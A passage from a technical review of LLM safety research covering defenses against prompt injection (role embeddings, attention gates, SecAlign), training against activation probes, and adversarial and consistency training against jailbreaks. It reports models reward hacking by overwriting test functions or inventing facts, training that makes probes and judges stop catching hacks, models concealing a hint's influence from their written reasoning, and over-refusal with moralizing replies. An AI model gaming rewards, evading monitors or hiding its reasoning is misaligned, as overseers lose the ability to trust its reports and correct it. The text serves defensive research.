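The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. A real embedding has thousands of numbers, so ASIDE rotates them in pairs, turning $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots)$ into $(-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$.

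A developer could instead learn a second embedding table for data, but this would double the table's size and require a lot of text with labeled roles. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3 8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

The model has never seen rotated embeddings, so it has to learn to read them through fine-tuning. It could learn to reverse the rotation in its first layers, which would erase the mark. To check, Zverev and colleagues compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B with and without ASIDE at the last token of each prompt. Their cosine similarity rose from about 0 to 0.8 by the eighth layer and then fell to about 0.7, so the difference persisted. With ISE, the similarity exceeded 0.9. They also gave the tokens of an injected command ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones. The model then obeyed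 the command almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation itself contributes to the protection.

### Separation scores and their cost

The standard test of separation, SEP, has 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. It inserts an unrelated command into the instruction, where the model should obey it, and then into the data, where the model should ignore it. If a model obeys 60 of 100 commands in the instruction, its utility score is 60%. If it ignores 45 of those 60 when they appear in the data, its separation score is 45/60, or 75%.

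Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, without any examples of injections. Their baseline used delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data. The table gives the results for four models, in percent.

| Model | Separation: delimiters | Separation: ISE | Separation: ASIDE | Utility: delimiters | Utility: ISE | Utility: ASIDE |
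|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 36.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 66.3 |

ASIDE also achieved the best separation on the other two models, but utility fell. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 70.3% to 63.0%. On Mistral 7B, separation rose by 44.1 points while utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the Mistral drop to a brittle measure, because a second test of answer quality did not show one. On that test, ASIDE stayed within three points of the baseline for every model, and ISE scored highest on all six.

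Better separation gave some protection against real injections. Averaged over the six models, ASIDE reduced the success rate of injections in ordinary text from 14.7% to 4.9%, and of injections in code from 15.3% to 8.8%. On a set of harder attacks, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B and only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. ISE was little better than delimiters on average.

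Wu and colleagues had found a clear benefit from ISE on the same kind of test. With Llama 2 13B, it cut the average attack success rate from 49.4% to 33.7%. Zverev and colleagues, who used a newer version of the training data and a different search for training settings, measured 45.3% without ISE and 44.2% with it on the same model. ISE's benefit may therefore depend on details of the fine-tuning.

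### Training on examples of injections

Three related methods, which Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and others developed, keep the architecture and teach the model to respect delimiters.

*StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, in which a program in front of the model puts the instruction and the data into separate parts of the prompt. The training set includes data with injected commands, paired with answers that don't follow them. The trained models resisted a wide range of handwritten attacks, with little loss of ability.

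*SecAlign* (2024) replaced supervised fine-tuning with DPO. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the instruction is to provide a recipe for a given dish, and the data is "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one is about yoga.

When Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, the model often returned nothing at all. SecAlign always puts the injection at the end of the data during training, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even one from the user. The improved recipe, Meta SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the beginning and has the model write its own training answers instead of taking them from an old dataset. The table gives the results in percent, and AgentDojo, WASP and InjecAgent are the benchmarks that test agents.

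| Test | Original model | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| AgentDojo: attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| WASP: tasks completed | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| InjecAgent: attack success | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SEP: attack success | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |

The rise in completed AgentDojo tasks is specific to this model, which had often failed to produce a working tool call or had repeated its calls endlessly. Meta SecAlign also worked on four other models, with 4 to 109 billion parameters. On Qwen3.6-27B, it reduced AgentDojo attack success from 26.7% to 2.2%, while completed tasks fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. The protection carried over to agents even though the training data consisted of generic single-turn instructions. A developer with a DPO stage could adopt the method by adding a file of preference pairs and putting untrusted text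 in either a new message type or the existing one for tool outputs.

### Data and architecture on the same tests

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B with and without ISE, on clean data and on data that included injections, so their results show how much each change contributes. The version trained with delimiters and injections is essentially StruQ. The figures are average attack success rates in percent.

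| Training data | Injection at the end: delimiters | Injection at the end: ISE | Injection at both ends: delimiters | Injection at both ends: ISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.4 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 38.9 |
| With injections | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

Changing the data helped far more than changing the architecture. The training injections came only at the end, and the model with delimiters blocked nearly all attacks placed there. ISE gave a worthwhile improvement when the attacker also put text at the beginning. Meta SecAlign addresses the same gap by varying the injection's position in the training data, so ISE's advantage over this newer recipe might be smaller.

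Kariyappa and Suh compared delimiters, ISE and AIR on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same injection examples for each. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time with any of the three methods, but they were too weak to be informative, since they succeeded less than 4% of the time even without injection training. Differences appeared under attacks optimized with gradients, which AIR resisted best.

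### Gates on attention

The most extensive comparison comes from Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, who put the role mark inside the attention layers. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head decides how much a token draws on every earlier token. Their method gives each head a table of learned gates between 0 and 1, one for each pair of roles. The roles are trusted text, untrusted text and the delimiters of the chat format. If $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score from token $i$ to token $j$, the new attention weight is

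$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_{c_i c_k})\, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $c_i$ is the role of token $i$ and $\sigma(g)$ is the gate. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command, with 0.5 on each. Gates of 1 and 0.1 turn these into 0.5 and 0.05. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the request gets 0.91 and the injection 0.09. Other heads can keep reading the untrusted text, so the model can still summarize it.

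Shilov and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the gates, using Meta SecAlign's preference data and DPO. For Llama-3.3-70B, they trained 46,080 gate values, compared with 349 million parameters in Meta SecAlign's adapter. The table compares the two methods on fixed attacks, in percent. Task completion was measured without an attack.

| Test | Attack success: original | Attack success: Meta SecAlign | Attack success: gates | Tasks completed: original | Tasks completed: Meta SecAlign | Tasks completed: gates |
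|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| AgentDyn | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
| WASP | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 62.2 |

With the same data, the gates blocked slightly more attacks, but they reduced the number of tasks the model completed on AgentDyn by nearly half. Their advantage in blocking attacks was much larger when the attacks adapted to the defense.

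On prompts unlike the training data, the gates also hurt performance less than Meta SecAlign did. On MMLU-Pro with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3%, the gated version 54.8% and Meta SecAlign 16.1%. Meta SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the actual question. Chen and colleagues, however, report almost no loss on this benchmark, with 67.7% before their training and 67.6% after. The two groups also report different scores for the original model, so they must have set up the test differently. Shilov and colleagues say that more varied training data might fix Meta SecAlign's failures.

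Each attention head needs its own gates. Reducing attention to untrusted text equally in all heads of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, worked less well than the trained gates. At one setting, the model completed about as many AgentDojo tasks under attack as it did with the trained gates (60.8% compared with 59.6%), but 11.1% of attacks succeeded instead of 1.1%. A stronger setting reduced attack success to 1.5%, but the model then completed only 50.8% of tasks.

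The gates also made the model worse at warning about injections. In a test that asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarize emails and report any injections, the original model flagged 11.0% of them and the gated model only 3.1%. Some heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text, and with only those heads' gates active, the model flagged 28.2%.

In this comparison, Shilov and colleagues tried several ways of adding ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, but every version lost the ability to call tools. The best version completed 10% of AgentDojo tasks, and completion rates on the other three agent tests were near zero. Three of ASIDE's original developers took part in the study, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the failure. GPT-OSS-20B had learned to use tools before the change, and the retraining used a narrow set of single-turn examples. Introducing the rotation before teaching the model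 to use tools might avoid the problem, but neither study tested this.

### What a role mark cannot guarantee

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that no model can prevent every injection if instructions and data share embeddings and nothing enforces their separation. The argument has three parts: the model cannot reliably recover where a token came from, untrusted text affects its decisions through attention, and finite training cannot cover every way of phrasing a command.

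ISE and ASIDE address the first problem by marking each token with its source. They don't enforce the separation, because marked tokens still pass through the same attention layers and the model has to learn what the mark means. Learned gates weaken the second path but don't close it, because a gate never reaches exactly zero. All of these methods still depend on a finite set of training examples.

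Even perfect separation would leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that false data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions. For example, an invoice listing the attacker's account number could misdirect a payment without containing any command. Some tasks also require the model to follow instructions in outside text, such as a software installation guide.

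### Labels, serving and retraining

An architectural mark needs a role label for every token, during both training and use. ASIDE's code takes two lists of equal length, one with the tokens and one with a 0 for each instruction token and a 1 for each data token. The software around the model fills in the second list, so an attacker cannot change a label by writing a fake delimiter into an email.

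Meta SecAlign also relies on the surrounding software to put untrusted text in the right message. Both approaches fail if that software mislabels text, for example when a user pastes an attacker's email into their own request. Labels can also be hard to assign when a single source contains both trusted and untrusted text. For WASP, which tests agents on websites, Shilov and colleagues marked other users' text as untrusted and the site's fixed buttons and menus as trusted.

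An architectural method takes extra work because the labels have to reach the model itself. Standard serving software passes on only the tokens, so the developer has to modify it. Shilov and colleagues ran their gated models on a modified version of vLLM, a widely used serving program. Their gates also require standard attention and do not work directly with linear attention, a less compute-intensive alternative that some newer models use.

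Existing models need retraining, though not from scratch. Zverev and colleagues updated all the weights of models with up to 13 billion parameters, using basic instruction tuning. Training took at most three hours on machines with eight H100 processors. But a developer with a finished chat model might have to repeat much of its post-training to keep skills such as tool use. Learned gates need much less retraining because the original weights stay fixed.

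### Adoption by large developers

No large developer is publicly known to use segment embeddings, ASIDE or learned gates in a production model. Researchers at Zoom and NVIDIA helped develop ISE and AIR, but neither paper reports that its method is used in a product.

The known defenses of large developers involve training. OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models to rank instructions by source, and Chen and colleagues say commercial models give tool outputs a lower priority. Meta's research group helped develop Meta SecAlign and released 8- and 70-billion-parameter models trained with it, under licenses that permit commercial use.

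In Chen and colleagues' tests, injections on AgentDojo succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, whose injected commands are mostly harmless, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. These models resisted attacks on agents without strictly separating instructions from data. Their architectures are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether training alone made them resistant.

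## Can readings of a model's activations serve as a training signal?

Unlike role marks and learned gates, a probe reads a model's activations without changing what the model computes. It can estimate, for example, whether a response is a reward hack. A developer can use such readings to penalize unwanted behavior during training, which might catch problems missed by a grader that reads only the text. (GRAFT also uses a monitor, but only to choose which weights a response updates.) Training against a probe could make its readings unreliable, though, and the developer would then lose a way to check the finished model.

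### Reward penalties and loss terms

In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward. Training then makes high-scoring responses less likely, and no gradient flows through the probe. The developer can instead add the score to the loss, so backpropagation runs through the probe and adjusts the model's weights to lower the score directly.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, express the difference in one equation. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, which are methods for understanding what happens inside a model. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score for a response $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that the model writes it. With one score per response, the gradient of the average score is

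$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes which responses the model writes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes the score of a given response}}$$

Training can lower a probe's average score by making the model hack less often or by lowering the score the probe gives each hack. Suppose the model hacks half the time, and the probe scores hacks 0.9 and honest answers 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The average falls to 0.18 if the model learns to hack only a tenth of the time, or if it hacks as often as before but the score for a hack drops to 0.26. A reward penalty pushes only toward the first outcome, while a loss term with a gradient through the probe pushes toward both.

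A reward penalty can still affect the probe indirectly, because every update changes the model's weights and therefore its activations. The developer can take the readings from a frozen copy of the model instead, so that a given response always gets the same score.

The reward penalty is easier to add to an ordinary pipeline than a loss term, because the developer only has to record activations while the model writes or run the finished responses through the model again. But a loss term also works in supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward.

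### The case for leaving internals alone

Some alignment researchers think developers should not use readings of a model's activations as a training signal. A misaligned model might behave well during tests, and these readings could reveal the misalignment. But if the model has been trained to produce good readings, a good reading no longer shows that it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

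*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes both and agrees with them about language models, but proposes an exception for systems in which one part holds beliefs, another holds desires, and rewards update only the desires. A probe that reads the beliefs could then supply a reward without training directly undermining the probe. Byrnes argues that the human brain works somewhat like this, since people feel compassion for a friend they merely believe to be suffering. The separation is imperfect, because training could still reinforce a deceptive plan that went undetected. Language models have no such division, though one commenter suggested that gradient routing might create it.

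The dispute became sharper in early 2026, when Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, answered the critics with several arguments:

- All training optimizes a stand-in for what developers want. Whether this is more harmful for internals than for outputs is an empirical question.
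- Some goals are easier to specify with internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.
- Interpretability has not yet proved itself as a test. Nanda knew of no lie detector worth trusting, so the check that critics want to protect may not be worth much.

Nanda was more worried about refitting the probe repeatedly during training than about keeping it frozen. A frozen probe might stop working, but the developer could probably fit another afterward. Repeated refitting might produce a model that no probe can read.

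Some commenters were not persuaded. One replied that developers most need a detector that training has not touched. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals, but one who trains on internals has nothing left to check. This commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The reply in the thread was that interpretability includes many tools, some of which may keep working when others fail. Another commenter guessed that reward penalties would be worse than loss terms, because a loss term would disable only the probe in use, whereas a reward penalty might affect many.

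Nanda's post left four questions open. Can a developer fit a new probe after training against a frozen one? How much harder is it to break a probe without gradients? Do other interpretability tools still work afterward? And does the approach achieve anything that existing methods can't? Experiments published in November 2026 provide evidence on all of these except whether other interpretability tools still work.

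### Reward penalties in three environments

Wong and colleagues, including Nanda, built three environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack without any prompting or fine-tuning toward it:

- **Coding.** The model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it can overwrite the function that runs the tests.
- **Medical chat.** The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, but also 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess.
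- **Biographies.** The reward depends on the number of facts as well as their accuracy, so inventing facts can pay.

Every experiment used ten random seeds. In the coding environment, a run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions or if the model's ability to solve problems collapsed.

The simplest designs mostly failed. One used a probe that the researchers had fitted to other datasets, and another used the language model Qwen3-235B as a judge. Each flagged response lost 3 points, but most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

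A monitor's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so the model could not learn any pattern in the errors. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real probe and judge, even where the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

A 90% accurate monitor can be enough to make hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt. An undetected hack earns 3.5 points and a detected one earns 0.5, so a hack earns 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it would earn 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points on average without false alarms, and 1.25 with them. This advantage lasts only while the monitor stays 90% accurate, and the real monitors became less accurate.

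### Did the probe still work?

To check the probe, Wong and colleagues had it score the same responses using the original model's activations and then the trained model's. After training with the simple probe penalty, the scores were lower by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then fitted a probe to hacks from three earlier unmonitored runs of the coding environment. When they repeated those runs with this probe as a penalty, no run ended in hacking and the probe's scores did not shift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores fell by 0.32. In a separate run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, but the probe's scores still drifted down by about 0.2. A developer therefore can't conclude from good behavior that the probe still works.

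Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) had earlier trained models against probes, using both penalties and loss terms. Wong and colleagues summarize that work as showing that training could produce either honesty or a model that defeats the monitor. Contrary to the earlier work, Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift the probe's readings, so blocking the gradient may not avoid the problem.

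### Designs that worked better

When the monitor's penalty made up a larger part of the reward, fewer runs ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's readings shifted somewhat more. With a penalty proportional to the probe's score and twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers.

Screening drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them. When a probe did the flagging, screening left the readings unchanged but did not reliably prevent hacking. Even screening with the true labels failed to prevent it in four of ten runs. It removed every successful hack, but the model could still learn from failed attempts and from correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, and nothing taught it that hacking was bad.

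Better judges helped. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B were about equally accurate before training (85.2% and 85.7%), but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Easier training problems also helped, because the model earned more reward without hacking. All unmonitored runs ended in hacking when the original model could solve 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve 49%.

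Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. Compared with unmonitored training, the probe reduced hacking in medical chat by 22.4 percentage points and the judge by 23.2, which brought the rate down to that of models trained without the loophole. The probe reduced performance by 1.2 points, and the judge did not affect it.

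For biographies, the judge, which needs only text, reduced hacking by 86.2 points, while the probe, which needs activations, reduced it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of the hacks in its own dataset but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

### The same signal with and without gradients

Fel and colleagues compared using a probe in a loss term with using it as a reward, in two settings. In one, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file it was forbidden to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. In the other, they trained two models, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B without its refusal training, to stop giving harmful answers. The loss term used a linear probe, while the reward came from a fixed direction in the activations of a frozen copy of the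 model.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) made a similar comparison with GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems. Their monitor is based on Representational Effective Theory (RET), which condenses the history of a model's activations into a small set of numbers whose next values can be predicted from their current ones. One of these numbers gives a hacking score for each token. They fitted the monitor on synthetic text from another model before reinforcement learning began, then kept it frozen. In the reward version, they subtracted 4 points for each flagged token and also withheld the 4 points for passing the tests from heavily flagged responses.

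The table shows whether the behavior fell and whether the original monitor still worked. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1. Detection scores are balanced accuracy for the puzzle and AUROC for harmful answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad response scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. On both detection scores, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Experiment | Behavior: no gradient through monitor | Behavior: gradient through monitor | Detection: before training | Detection: no gradient | Detection: gradient |
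|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, Qwen3.5-9B | Almost no cheating | Almost no cheating | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 |
| Harmful answers, Mistral-7B | Harmfulness 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.70 → 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B | Harmfulness 0.71 → 0.01 | 0.71 → 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Programming, GPT-OSS-20B | Hacking near zero in all three runs | Hacking returned in all three runs | Flags all hacks | Flags nearly all hacks | Flags none |

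Blocking the gradient protected the monitor in every case, which is relevant to Nanda's question about how much gradients matter. The harmfulness comparison also changed the type of reading, so Fel and colleagues ran a control that used the same probe as a reward, and detection stayed at 0.84–0.86. Goodfire has an interest in showing that training on internals is safe, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu, at Carnegie Mellon University, independently reached a similar result.

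In the harmfulness experiment, models trained with the reward refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for models trained with the loss term. With much longer training, the reward-trained models' answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals. A frozen copy keeps the scores stable, but the model can still learn to write poor answers that score well.

The RET monitor may not have been essential. A linear probe did about as well when used as a reward penalty, suppressing hacking in all three runs while the model solved more held-out problems honestly. When used as loss terms, both the linear probe and the main RET monitor eventually failed in every run. A variant of RET with a different scoring layer kept hacking near zero in two of three runs, but the monitor no longer flagged known hacks in those runs.

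### Fitting a new probe

The results are encouraging on Nanda's question about replacement probes. In the number puzzle, a new linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint, including those where the original had fallen almost to chance. For harmful answers, new probes scored 0.84–0.86 after 50 updates, whether Fel and colleagues had kept the training probe fixed or refitted it after every update. Repeated refitting therefore did not make the model unreadable in the way Nanda feared. However, the harmfulness results come from one seed per setting, and training at a large company could apply far more pressure.

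A monitor that stops catching hacks during training may sometimes need only a new threshold. After 720 steps with a loss term, the main RET monitor raised no alarm on any of 278 known hacks. Its AUROC for individual tokens was still above 0.99, so it almost always scored hacking tokens higher than ordinary ones, but the scores were too low to trigger the alarm. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest recalibrating the monitor during training but did not test this.

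### Penalizing what the model relies on

A loss term can also target how the model uses a concept instead of whether the concept is present. Fel and colleagues tried this on sycophancy that the open model OLMo 3 7B picks up during DPO. A language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data, so there was little for a filter to remove.

They first computed a direction $v$ for sycophancy from differences in activations. If $z$ is the activation and $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers one answer to the other, the penalty is the average of

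$$\big[(\nabla_z m \cdot v)\,(z \cdot v)\big]^2$$

The expression in brackets estimates how much the direction contributes to the preference. If $m$ rises by 2 for each unit along $v$, and the activation extends 3 units along $v$, the contribution is 6 and the penalty is 36. If the preference doesn't depend on $v$, the penalty is zero, even though the activation still contains the concept.

With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept almost all the benefits of the training. Filtering, inoculation prompting and a probe-based reward achieved little more than a lower learning rate would have. Preventative steering did moderately well. The penalty also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The original direction still detected sycophancy well after training (an AUROC of 0.93, down from 0.98), and a new probe detected it perfectly. These results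 are the clearest evidence that training on internals can do something the data-only alternatives in the comparison could not.

### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire suggested resolving the dispute by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This works only if the second set remains reliable after training against the first.

How widely training against a probe affects a model's layers depends on whether gradients pass through the probe. Wong and colleagues fitted probes at five layers but used only the one at layer 22 for a reward penalty. After training, readings had shifted at layers 18 and 22 but had not fallen at layers 9, 27 and 35. When Fel and colleagues instead sent gradients through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. These results contradict the commenter's guess that reward penalties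 would do the wider damage.

Judges that read text were less independent of one another. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. A developer who trains with one language-model judge and tests with another may therefore miss the same hacks with both.

None of these experiments tested a probe for hidden deception, the case that critics most want to protect. The researchers could count the bad behavior directly, so they knew when a probe had failed and had the labels to fit another. For deception that no one has noticed, a developer would have to fit the new probe to staged examples. Fel and colleagues, as well as Ustaomeroglu and Qu, tested their monitors after training by feeding existing responses through the trained models. These tests don't show that a monitor would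 catch new misbehavior by the models themselves.

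## Does deeper access make models more robust than better training data does?

A robust model keeps behaving well when someone writes prompts to make it misbehave. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training aim for robustness by working on the model's activations, while BCT and Meta SecAlign use training examples. Researchers have rarely tried both approaches on the same models. The closest thing to a direct test is the October 2025 study by Irpan and colleagues, which covered four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

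### Matching words or matching activations

Both methods in that study pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version of it, which adds a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion. BCT trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the answer $y$ that it gave to the clean one, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{wrapped}})$. ACT instead minimizes the squared distance between the model's residual streams on the two prompts, over the ending that the prompts share.

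Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether clean activations would help by copying them into Gemma 2 2B while it read wrapped prompts. This simulates a model trained until this kind of loss reaches zero. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

Training captured less than half of that gain. After ACT, the same model avoided sycophancy 64% of the time. One likely reason is that the copying covered every position in the prompt, whereas ACT covers only the shared ending. ACT is limited this way because training at all positions made the model's behavior diverge.

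ACT and BCT performed about equally on sycophancy, though ACT tended to reduce it slightly more and BCT tended to help MMLU accuracy slightly more. Their results differed more on jailbreaks. The table adds 95% confidence intervals and a combined run to the earlier averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent.

| Test | ACT | BCT | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 38.1 (35.7–40.5) | 5.7 (4.7–6.8) | 6.6 (5.4–7.7) |
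| Harmless requests answered | 88.3 (81.8–94.2) | 75.5 (66.5–83.8) | 75.7 (66.7–84.2) |

BCT's advantage in blocking jailbreaks is far too large to be noise. ACT's advantage on harmless requests is less certain because it comes from only 191 requests and the intervals overlap. The two methods may also have a similar trade-off between safety and helpfulness, with the selected models at different points on it. Irpan and colleagues selected each model by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some BCT settings they did not select lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. Nobody has compared the methods at the same rate of refusing harmless requests.

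The combined run behaved like BCT alone. ACT works best with a very small loss weight (0.0001, compared with 1 for BCT), so BCT's gradients may have outweighed ACT's. A better balance between the losses might change the result.

Irpan and colleagues expected ACT either to fail to train or to clearly beat BCT, but neither happened. They consider BCT easier to use in production because it requires no code for reading activations.

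### When a model hides what influenced it

BCT trains the model on clean answers, which never mention the user's hint, so it also discourages the model from mentioning the hint. The model could then keep following the hint without admitting it, which would make its written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Measuring attack success and refusals would not reveal this problem.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They measured how often responses acknowledged a hint when it had switched the model to the wrong answer. BCT substantially reduced that rate in both models, including for kinds of hint absent from its training data.

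Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to equalize how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint. Let $p$ be that rate with the hint and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it. If $T$ is 1 for a response that gives the hinted answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

Suppose the model picks the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. A response that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Nothing else in the response affects the reward, so the model can still mention the hint without penalty.

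On the hint used in training, BCT reduced sycophancy more than rate matching did. On five other kinds of hint, the methods tied for Llama, while only rate matching helped GPT-OSS-20B on average. Rate matching did not significantly reduce acknowledgment for any of those five kinds, although it did for GPT-OSS-20B on the training hint. Rate matching worked with 64 questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. But rate matching used more computation, because the model had to write 128 responses to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 in total.

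Rate matching fixes a defect in the data-only method without using the model's activations. A developer can run it with prompts and a grader that can score a whole group of responses together. Imran and colleagues argue that ACT should suppress acknowledgment too, because it constrains the entire internal state, but they did not test ACT.

### Can one disturbance stand for many prompts?

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations to simulate prompts that nobody has written yet. If this works, it could cover far more phrasings of a harmful request than any dataset. But it searches only near the original request's activations, and a cleverly reworded request may produce activations far from those.

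*MixAT* (2025) tests the argument by comparing several kinds of adversarial training. One kind perturbs the embeddings, and latent adversarial training also perturbs later layers. A third trains on text, using 40 strategies to write persuasive paraphrases of harmful requests. The MixAT method paraphrases a request and then searches for a perturbation around the paraphrase. By default, it does this for half of the training batches and perturbs unparaphrased requests in the rest.

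The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. In the any-attack column, a request counts as broken if at least one of seven tests, including the plain request, produced a harmful answer.

| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Disturbed embeddings | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
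| Latent adversarial training (released model) | 22.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Latent adversarial training (retrained) | 30.0 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Paraphrased text | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG text | 0.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

Training with perturbed embeddings protected the model well against GCG, which appends odd-looking tokens, but not at all against PAIR, which rewords the request. Training on paraphrases had the opposite result. Perturbing embeddings therefore prepared the model for some unseen prompts, but not for the rewordings an ordinary person would try. Latent adversarial training protected against both kinds of attack better than perturbed embeddings did, though MixAT reports a failure to reproduce the released model's robustness with the public code.

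Training on paraphrases with added disturbances made the model much harder to attack than training on paraphrases alone. This is good evidence that deeper access can make a model more robust than better data alone, but some of the improvement came from the model refusing more requests. The MixAT model answered only 40% of the harmless requests, and its MT-Bench score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. Training on paraphrases alone lowered the score almost as much, to 58.6.

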